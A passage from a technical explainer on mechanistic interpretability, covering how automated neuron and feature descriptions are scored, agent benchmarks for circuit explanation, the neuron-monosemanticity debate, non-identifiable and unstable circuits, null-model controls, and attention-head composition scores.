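2. A simulator, also a language model, receives the description and some passages without their activations, and estimates the activation at each token.
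3. The score is the correlation between the estimated and the real activations.

Suppose a feature fires only on the word "cat". On "The cat sat near a dog", its activations might be (0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0). A simulator given the description "the word 'cat'" might predict (0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0), which gives a correlation of 1 because correlation ignores scale. Given the description "pets", it might predict (0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 10), and the correlation falls to 0.63.

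In detection scoring, which SAEBench uses, a judge model only predicts which passages should activate the feature. One yes-or-no answer per passage takes much less compute than a number per token, but the score doesn't measure where in the passage the feature fires or how strongly.

Both scores depend on which passages the experimenter chooses. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features, lists two automatic descriptions for one feature in GPT-2 small: "references to the word 'cat'" and "mentions of 'cat' and related terms". Suppose the feature responds only to the word itself, and the judge counts kittens, dogs and vets as "related terms". Suppose also that, out of 10,000 random passages, 20 contain "cat" and another 180 contain only a related term. The two descriptions would score as follows.

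| Test | "cat" | "cat" and related terms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top-activating passages detected | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy, half top-activating passages and half random ones without "cat" | 100% | 99% |
| Share of flagged passages that are correct, 10,000 random passages | 100% | 10% |
| Correlation with real activity, 10,000 random passages | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Every top-activating passage contains "cat", so these passages can't show that the second description is too broad. Adding random passages as negatives hardly helps, because fewer than 2% of them mention a related term. The experimenter can expose the problem by sampling text at its natural frequencies and counting the false alarms. It takes less work to include near misses, such as passages about kittens that never use the word "cat", because the second description would wrongly predict that the feature activates on all of them.

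Top-activating passages can also hide that a description is too narrow. If the feature fired strongly on "cat" and weakly on "kitten", the top passages would suggest that it does not respond to "kitten". Sampling from the whole range of activations would correct this.

Even a description that passes all these tests may describe something trivial, as the results for SAEs trained on random networks showed.

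### Testing a description by intervention

A stricter test uses the description to guide an intervention. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used both prediction and intervention to test descriptions of MLP neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Language-model agents experimented on the neurons and wrote the descriptions.

In the detection test, a judge was 95% accurate at predicting whether a neuron would fire when tested against random text. Even at that accuracy, most of the passages the judge flags can be false positives if the neuron rarely fires. For example, if the neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't, only about 16% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

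The simulation test measures errors by their effect on the model. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, and activations simulated from the description can undo some of that damage. For strong activations, the descriptions recovered 73% of the damage the researchers counted as restorable. If ablation raised the loss by 10 units and 8 were restorable, the descriptions would recover about 5.8 units. Mistakes on tokens where the neuron hardly matters barely lower this score, whereas correlation penalises them regardless of their effect.

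The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description identifies something that activates the neuron, but the description could still be too broad. For example, an agent told to write about cats and related things would probably use the word "cat", which would activate even a neuron that responds only to that word.

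These tests concern when a neuron fires. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows that a description of this kind can leave out what the neuron contributes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automated description doesn't mention John. To test the claim that the neuron adds "John", an experimenter would suppress it and check whether "John" becomes less likely in both prompts, then activate it in other prompts and check whether "John" becomes more likely.

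Researchers can also test descriptions by whether they help someone find useful neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using their top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and a readout of what each neuron adds to the output. The chosen neurons mostly detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the chosen neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Because the selection combined three sources of information, these results are only weak evidence about the descriptions alone.

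In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) score a description by how well the activation can be rebuilt from it. One copy of a language model turns a hidden vector into text, and another turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector closely matches the original. This test directly penalises vague descriptions, because they should give a poor match. But the two copies train together, so they could learn to use words differently from how a human reader would understand them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards interpretable or faithful explanations, and they checked their case studies with independent methods.

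### Descriptions with a known answer

FIND, a benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues released in 2023, avoids some of these difficulties by using functions whose code is known. The interpreter, typically a language model, runs a function on inputs of its choice and describes it in words or code. Suppose a function returns $3x + 2$ everywhere except between 40 and 50, where it returns 0. An interpreter that tries 1, 10 and 100 will describe a straight line and be right almost everywhere. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the descriptions generally captured a function's overall behaviour but missed local details.

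FIND treats each function as a black box, so it can't test whether a description of a circuit's parts is correct. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark built from 84 InterpBench models to test such descriptions. It leaves out IOI because an agent might remember the published circuit.

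An agent receives the circuit's components and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It has to describe each of the 163 components in the benchmark, describe each model's task, and give each component one of five role tags:

- An indicator detects a property of a single input.
- A mapper transforms the value at each position separately.
- A combiner merges two or more signals.
- An aggregator summarises several positions, for example by counting.
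- A router copies information from one position to another.

Khan and colleagues produced the reference answers by tracing each component to the RASP variable that InterpBench's designers had assigned to it. They also built an agent, HyVE, that observes a component, proposes a role for it, tests the proposal by intervention and tries again if the proposal fails.

In one example, HyVE used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to examine the program that calculates the fraction of tokens equal to "x". The first MLP's outputs for "x" were far from those for other tokens (a distance of 2.65), while the other tokens' outputs were close together (0.04 to 0.07), so HyVE proposed that the MLP detects "x". It then swapped the outputs for "x" and another token in both directions, with normalised effects of 0.97 and 0.99. The final description closely matched the reference.

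The table gives the results for four underlying models. The scores for test plans come from human ratings on 17 components.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role tags correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
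| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The tag scores overstate the agents' ability. In this benchmark, aggregators and routers are always attention heads, and components with the other three roles are always MLPs. Labelling every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper, without running any experiments, would be correct for 104 of the 163 components (64%), only three percentage points below Qwen's score.

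Task accuracy has a similar weakness, because an agent can often guess the task from the examples. On a subset of 31 tasks, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, an agent free to choose its own method. Both described 77% of the tasks correctly, but Claude Code ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model.

Description quality is the most informative of the three scores, but it depends little on testing. The score fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 when Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's validation stage. The tests in that stage were often weak. One agent proposed that an MLP that detects spam keywords works by combining features from earlier tokens. To test this, it planned to patch the MLP and ablate one neuron, and predicted that performance would get worse. Performance would get worse under almost any explanation that gives the MLP a role, so the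 experiment could not have refuted the claim about earlier tokens.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged every description as wrong, partly correct or correct, and the lower mark counted. This limits how much a judge can favour its own descriptions. To check the judges, two people independently graded 68 component descriptions without knowing which model had produced them. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For component descriptions, kappa was 0.83 between the two people and 0.76 between the people and the language models. For task descriptions, it was 0.96 and 0.80.

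The judges therefore grade much as people do when both can see the reference answer. But this agreement doesn't show that the reference answer is right, because that answer comes from the program rather than from measurements of the trained network. Some InterpBench circuits fail standard tests of whether the network follows its program.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a natural model, using ten components that Llama-3-8B uses or appears to use to add three numbers. Three people compared its descriptions with reference roles that the researchers had worked out by intervention. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had the best description score on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the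 models, but Gemini's reversal suggests that benchmark scores may not carry over to natural circuits.

### Do most neurons have one main job?

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which would make short descriptions of them impossible. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view in October 2026. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. A pole is one end of a neuron's range, since strongly positive and strongly negative activations can have different roles. About 7% of poles do two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are still unexplained.

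Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. The estimate depends on judging whether the contexts that activate a pole belong together, and Cammarata says it shifts with how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A tool that looked only at the preceding text reported that this neuron had unrelated jobs as well, but closer inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Such corrections are reasonable, but if auditors re-examine only the apparent exceptions, the share of neurons counted as having one job can only rise.

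The 90% figure is hard to compare with earlier ones. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but that was in GPT-2 XL and under a different standard. The blog thezvi makes the same objection in its coverage of the essay. A fairer comparison comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that Cammarata re-examined 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons and judged that about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling error for 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from how the neurons were graded.

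Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected to the grading. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. An invented example from Hyperdimensional, a newsletter sympathetic to Cammarata, shows why this is hard to settle. A neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, which seem unrelated until someone suggests "things made in Italy". That label could be what the neuron actually detects, or just a clever summary of the list.

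Testing predictions on new examples can distinguish between these descriptions. If the neuron detects Italian products, it should respond to scooters and espresso machines from Italy but not to shotguns from elsewhere. Cammarata's best-known example does well on this test. An image-model neuron that seemed to respond to both cats and the fronts of cars turned out to respond to pointed, V-shaped outlines, including those of flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes had the opposite effect.

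To check the 90% figure, auditors could fix each pole's description in advance and run detection tests with passages that almost match it, at both strong and weak activations. This would expose descriptions that are too broad, but it would not show that a pole has a single function, because a description like "cats, tax forms and Korean text" could predict a polysemantic neuron perfectly. To control for this, auditors could mix passages from two unrelated neurons and measure how often graders still find a single function.

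In Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges and colleagues answer part of the criticism, though for a different Qwen model. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, where only a few of each layer's MLPs run on each token, raised the loss by 2.9%. This partly justifies judging neurons mainly by their strong activations. They also grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits that drive and use them, and found that most neurons have either a single group or one that matters far more than the others.

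Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata less directly than it seems to, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions. Their "John" neuron has two unrelated jobs judging by the contexts that activate it, but only one judging by what it adds to the residual stream.

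Even perfect scores on these tests would not answer Nanda's other objection, that understanding some of a neuron's behaviour does not guarantee a complete picture. Tests of one neuron at a time would miss cases like the one in the Hindustan Times article, where a neuron that recognises pointed objects could play a part in a harmful plan when it fires together with one that represents socks.

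## When several explanations pass the same test

Each test scores one explanation at a time, so a perfect score leaves open whether an incompatible explanation would do equally well. The logic function XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs *p* and *q* is 1, shows how this can happen. Suppose a network computes it by two routes:

- Route A has a neuron for "*p* or *q*" and a neuron for "*p* and *q*", and subtracts the second from the first.
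- Route B has a neuron for "*p* without *q*" and a neuron for "*q* without *p*", and adds them.

The network outputs 1 if either route gives 1.

| *p* | *q* | Route A | Route B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

If an experimenter deletes route B, route A still gives the right output on every input, and vice versa. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, yet they describe different algorithms in different neurons. More data would not help choose between them, because the table already covers every possible input.

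Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can determine its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every circuit in it. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 with perfect accuracy.

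They then searched for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. One neuron often allows several readings. For example, a neuron that outputs *p* + *q* can take the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes "*p* or *q*" if any value above 0 counts as "on", and "*p* and *q*" if only 2 counts. The circuits averaged 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its variables. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

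The larger total probably overstates the problem. An exhaustive search counts two circuits separately even if they differ only by one harmless connection, and the gate readings only had to fit the neurons' values and were not tested with interventions. The 159 matches are more worrying because they passed a causal test.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope that language models, which have to use their neurons for many tasks, also have fewer explanations.

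Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about whether the problem persists in large models.

### How much discovered circuits vary

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can rerun circuit discovery under slightly different conditions and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They tested the models on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, and mostly used EAP-IG to find the circuits.

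Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two ten-edge circuits that share seven edges have an index of 7/13, or 0.54. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What changed between runs | Overlap | Circuit error |
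|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. The subject-verb circuits had errors of about 0.75 on the instruction-tuned Llama, so leaving them out could be much of the reason the error in the last row is low.

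Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When the researchers measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts makes this less of a problem for strong edges. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. The noise matters most for edges close to the cut-off, where a small change can add them to the circuit or remove them.

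Settings made a larger difference than data. On the instruction-tuned Llama, seven combinations of settings produced Greater-Than circuits of 10 to 33 edges. Six of the circuits had an error of 0.19 or 0.20, but their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1.

On IOI, circuits with 3 edges and with 12 edges both had an error of 0.69, meaning they disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so they are not successful explanations of IOI. Their errors may be equal because the circuits do almost nothing and the score comes from the ablated remainder of the model, rather than because they are rival explanations that pass the same test. Reporting the error of an empty circuit would settle this.

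Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which may shrink with more data or better estimates, from non-identifiability, which remains even with unlimited data, as in the XOR network. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

### Different circuits, same computation

Low overlap would matter less if the circuits did the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then the first five words again, and must produce the target. The researchers used four conditions that each drew words from a different band of frequency in the training data, and a control that sampled words by their natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia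 models, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger. It would be natural to conclude that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism. Three results count against this:

- Edges found for only one band also improved performance on the other bands.
- In every model but the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
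- Swapping internal signals between bands showed that they were interchangeable.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference phantom specialisation. To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. They used ablation to confirm that six of these models relied on different components for the two rules, and the method found differences in both structure and function in all six. On the main task, the method could reliably detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller differences.

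The result depends on testing the selected edges alone. Many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any component with an edge in the circuit. If a circuit contains only the edge from head 5 to head 9, these evaluations also keep head 5's edges to every other later component. Keeping these extra edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

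Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that discovery methods sample from a set of equivalent circuits. These circuits share a core, which suggests that they differ less fundamentally than the XOR network's two routes, which have no neurons in common. Most of the circuits seem to contain the same working part with different dispensable edges around it. But ACDC found all of them, so a second route that ACDC always prunes would not have appeared.

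### Same components, different tasks

High overlap can also mislead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests whether a circuit is consistent, meaning the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than others. The study covers six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

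For every example, they kept the top 10% of units, ranked by either EAP-IG or a related method called relevance patching (RelP). The task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
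| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific, and neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent. In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features behaved much like neurons.

Removing a component circuit usually did more damage than removing a random set with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, so most of these circuits would pass an ordinary test of necessity. These circuits contain parts the model needs for almost everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

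Fixing the circuit size at 10% of components explains some of this overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, that is about 23 of the 234 components, and EAP-IG fills over 90% of those places with MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two circuits that each contain 22 of them share at least 18, whatever the tasks. The finding is still a fair criticism of circuits chosen this way, but it doesn't show that the model solves addition and IOI in the same way.

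The discovery method also affected the circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

### Overlap by accident

Even the overlap number can depend on an unstated choice. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

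The two models' ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped by 0.666 on successful examples. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by list order. If the same fifty heads tie for ten places in both models, this rule picks the same ten in each. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, close to the random baseline of 0.155.

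The two models were trained separately, so low overlap could reflect a real difference between them. Sheng and Fu also ran their method repeatedly on a single model. The overlap between runs was 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. A circuit could therefore, largely by chance, come close to the 0.8 threshold that Méloux and colleagues propose. Although Méloux and colleagues compared edges and Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections, any fixed threshold has this weakness unless researchers also report the chance level.

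In all three 2026 studies, structural similarity between circuits was weak evidence about whether they share a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits that do the same computation, and Li and Subramani found similar circuits for unrelated tasks. Each group had to intervene on the model to find this out.

Two findings seem to conflict on whether circuits can be specific to one task. Li and Subramani found that removing the components exclusive to one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks about as much as that task. Sheng and Fu removed the parts of a multi-rule proof circuit that were absent from the corresponding single-rule circuits. In the sparse model, accuracy on multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. The difference between the findings is most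 likely due to the size of the units studied. Sheng and Fu's circuits consist of single neurons and attention channels, and Li and Subramani also found specificity at the level of neurons.

Findings on stability also appear to conflict. Li and Subramani's component circuits recur reliably, while the edge circuits in the variance study often do not. A head can stay in the circuit while the edges connecting it to other heads change, so anyone claiming that a circuit is stable needs to say whether they mean its components or its edges.

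### Running the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found "active" brain regions because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes the same kind of check for neural networks. Researchers would apply the whole method to a system known to lack the mechanism and see whether it still returns an explanation.

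The paper's own demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. On 300 film reviews, some directions in its hidden vectors correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the vectors did better than chance, even though the model had learned nothing about sentiment. Sparse autoencoders and non-linear alignment maps have produced similar false positives on untrained networks.

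For a circuit-finding method, the test could work as follows:

1. Run the method on the trained model and record the circuit's faithfulness, say 0.90.
2. Make 20 copies of the model with new random weights.
3. Run the same method on each copy, and score each circuit against the output of the copy it came from.
4. Count how many copies reach 0.90. Add one to this count and divide by 21.

If no copy reaches 0.90, the result is 1/21 (about 0.048), just below the usual 5% threshold. If four copies do, it is 5/21 (0.24), so the original score is unimpressive.

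Fully random weights are a weak control, because a trained model differs from them in many ways unrelated to the task. The paper therefore lists other controls, such as randomising one block, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained model. For an IOI circuit, a partly trained model that has learned grammar but cannot yet do IOI would be a better control than fully random weights. Li and Subramani's random sets of components are a related control within the trained model.

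These controls can expose a method that finds circuits everywhere, but they don't help us choose between two circuits that are both better than chance. Networks with random weights would rarely compute XOR, so routes A and B would both pass.

### Accepting both circuits

One response is to stop expecting a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different entities but make the same predictions. If explanations only have to be useful, having several may be harmless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a method should then report all the equivalent explanations, because reporting only one suggests more certainty than the evidence supports.

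Whether this is acceptable for the XOR network depends on how someone wants to use the explanation. Either route is enough to predict the output on all four inputs. But an engineer who deletes route A to stop the network from computing XOR will fail, because route B still computes it.

### Preferring the shorter circuit

Another response is to choose the simplest explanation that passes. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make this precise with description length, the number of bits needed to state something. Among explanations $E$ of a model $M$, they look for

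$$\min_E L(E) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(M, E) \le \epsilon$$

where $L(E)$ is the explanation's length, $d$ measures how far it departs from the model, and $\epsilon$ is the largest departure the user will tolerate. Since nobody can measure $L(E)$ directly, they bound it by the sum of two costs. Representation complexity covers each kind of part, described once, and the wiring between the parts. Interpretation complexity is the cost of relating those parts to concepts a person understands. Breaking a model into simpler parts gives a shorter explanation only if it saves at least as much on the first cost as it adds to the second.

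For the XOR network, the representation cost depends on which gates the description may use:

| Gates allowed | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "or", "not" | 4 gates of 3 kinds | 5 gates of 3 kinds |
| "and", "or", "without" | 3 gates of 3 kinds | 3 gates of 2 kinds |

If the vocabulary includes "not", route A is "(*p* or *q*) and not (*p* and *q*)", which uses one gate fewer than route B. If it has "without" instead, both routes need three gates, but route B uses one kind of gate twice, so its description is shorter. The preferred circuit therefore changes with the vocabulary, even though the network stays the same. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that complexity depends partly on the interpreter. Fixing the vocabulary would make comparisons repeatable, but a preference for A over B would still reflect that choice of vocabulary. If the network contained two identical copies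 of route A, we couldn't use any measure of length to choose between them.

Preferring the shorter explanation can also mean choosing an incomplete one. The XOR network has both routes, and Gauderis and colleagues' strict criterion would require an explanation to include both, because the reader must be able to reconstruct every component from it. They also allow a looser version that compares only the overall output, and the shorter route alone would pass that version.

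### Adding interventions that separate them

The remaining option is to ask the network more questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an explanation's error as

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the chosen collection of questions, which can include interventions, and $D$ measures the difference between two answers. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error. If $\mu$ contains only the four XOR inputs, both routes have an error of 0.

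Swapping one route's neurons distinguishes between the two explanations, because if either is correct, only its own circuit's neurons should matter. The table shows four swaps in two networks. In the original network, either route alone is enough to produce the behaviour. In the second, a constant signal from elsewhere in the network cancels route B. Both routes would still pass the isolation test in the second network, because isolating route B would delete that signal along with everything else outside the route.

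| Input (*p*, *q*) | Swap | A predicts | B predicts | Either route enough | B cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A's neurons from (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | B's neurons from (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | A's neurons from (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | B's neurons from (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second network, the interventions single out route A because it predicts every result and route B predicts none. Over all eight questions, A therefore has an error of 0 and B has an error of 0.5.

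In the first network, explanations A and B each get two swaps wrong, for an error of 0.25. The extra questions show that both are incomplete and that the correct account is "either route is enough", but they give no reason to prefer A or B. A researcher who had considered only those two would have to think of the third explanation to benefit from the test.

Of the three answers, interventions are the best for finding out which mechanism a network uses, because only they add evidence about the network. They also take the most work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The XOR example had two known routes, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and a backup could involve more than two heads.

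Routes A and B always agree on normal inputs, so any swap that separates them puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Someone who only wants to explain normal behaviour could reasonably object that these states are irrelevant. But they matter to anyone who plans to edit the network, because an edit creates this kind of state.

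## How components communicate through the residual stream, and how that is measured

An edge in a circuit is a claim that an earlier component, the writer, adds a signal to the residual stream and a later component, the reader, uses it. Researchers have built measures of this communication from the model's weights, which determine which signals a reader could pick up, and from its activations, which show which signals are present on a given prompt.

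### Three ways into an attention head

An attention head computes its queries, keys, values and output with four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. They affect the rest of the model only through two products:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K \qquad\qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The QK matrix determines where the head attends. If $x_i$ is the stream at the current position and $x_j$ the stream at an earlier one, the attention score is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, up to a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The OV matrix determines what the head moves, since the head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$.

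Now split the stream at each position into the writer's output and everything else, $x_i = \bar{x}_i + W^w_{OV} u_i$, where $u_i$ is the weighted average of the vectors the writer attended to. Substituting this into the reader's score gives four terms:

$$\bar{x}_i^\top W^r_{QK}\bar{x}_j \;+\; \bar{x}_i^\top W^r_{QK}W^w_{OV}u_j \;+\; (W^w_{OV}u_i)^\top W^r_{QK}\bar{x}_j \;+\; (W^w_{OV}u_i)^\top W^r_{QK}W^w_{OV}u_j$$

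The first term does not involve the writer. The writer contributes to the second term through the reader's keys (K-composition), to the third through the queries (Q-composition), and to the fourth through both. Making the same substitution in the reader's output gives a term in which the writer contributes through the values (V-composition).

| Type | Matrix product | What the writer's signal changes |
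|---|---|---|
| K-composition | $W^r_{QK}\,W^w_{OV}$ | how well an earlier position matches the query |
| Q-composition | $(W^r_{QK})^\top W^w_{OV}$ | what the reader looks for |
| V-composition | $W^r_{OV}\,W^w_{OV}$ | what the reader moves |

Elhage and colleagues call products like these virtual weights, because they act as a direct connection between two components that may be many layers apart. The virtual weight between two MLP neurons is a single number, because each neuron reads along one direction and writes along another.

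### The induction head

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. Given "Mary Smith met John, and Mary", they predict "Smith" by K-composition:

1. At "Smith", a previous-token head attends to "Mary" and writes into the stream that the preceding token was "Mary".
2. At the second "Mary", the induction head's query looks for a position that follows an earlier "Mary".
3. The key at "Smith" contains the signal from the first step, so the two match.
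4. The induction head attends to "Smith" and copies it to the output.

A toy version shows what the matrices do. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the stream has four dimensions, two for the current token $c$ and two for the previous token $p$. The writer copies $c$ from the position before into the $p$ slots. The reader's score is $c_i \cdot p_j$, the match between the current token here and the previous token there. In blocks of two dimensions,

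$$W^r_{QK}W^w_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The product compares the current token directly with the token the writer copied. The Q-composition product is zero because the reader's query does not use the $p$ slots. If the reader's values do not use them either, the V-composition product is also zero.

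Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in a two-layer model without MLPs and supported it with evidence besides the size of the product. The induction heads kept working on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. The eigenvalues of the K-composition term were also overwhelmingly positive, which is expected of a matrix that matches tokens with themselves but not of every large product.

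To test whether V-composition mattered, researchers recorded the model's attention patterns, held them fixed, and removed every path that ran through the values of two heads in a row. The loss barely changed. This supports leaving V-composition out of the account of this model, but provides little evidence about deeper models.

### The composition score and its chance level

Elhage and colleagues measured the strength of a connection with what later papers call the composition score,

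$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|}$$

where $W$ is the writer's output matrix, $R$ is the reader's matrix for the chosen type of composition, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the toy example every norm is $\sqrt{2}$, so the K-composition score is $\sqrt{2}/2$, or 0.71.

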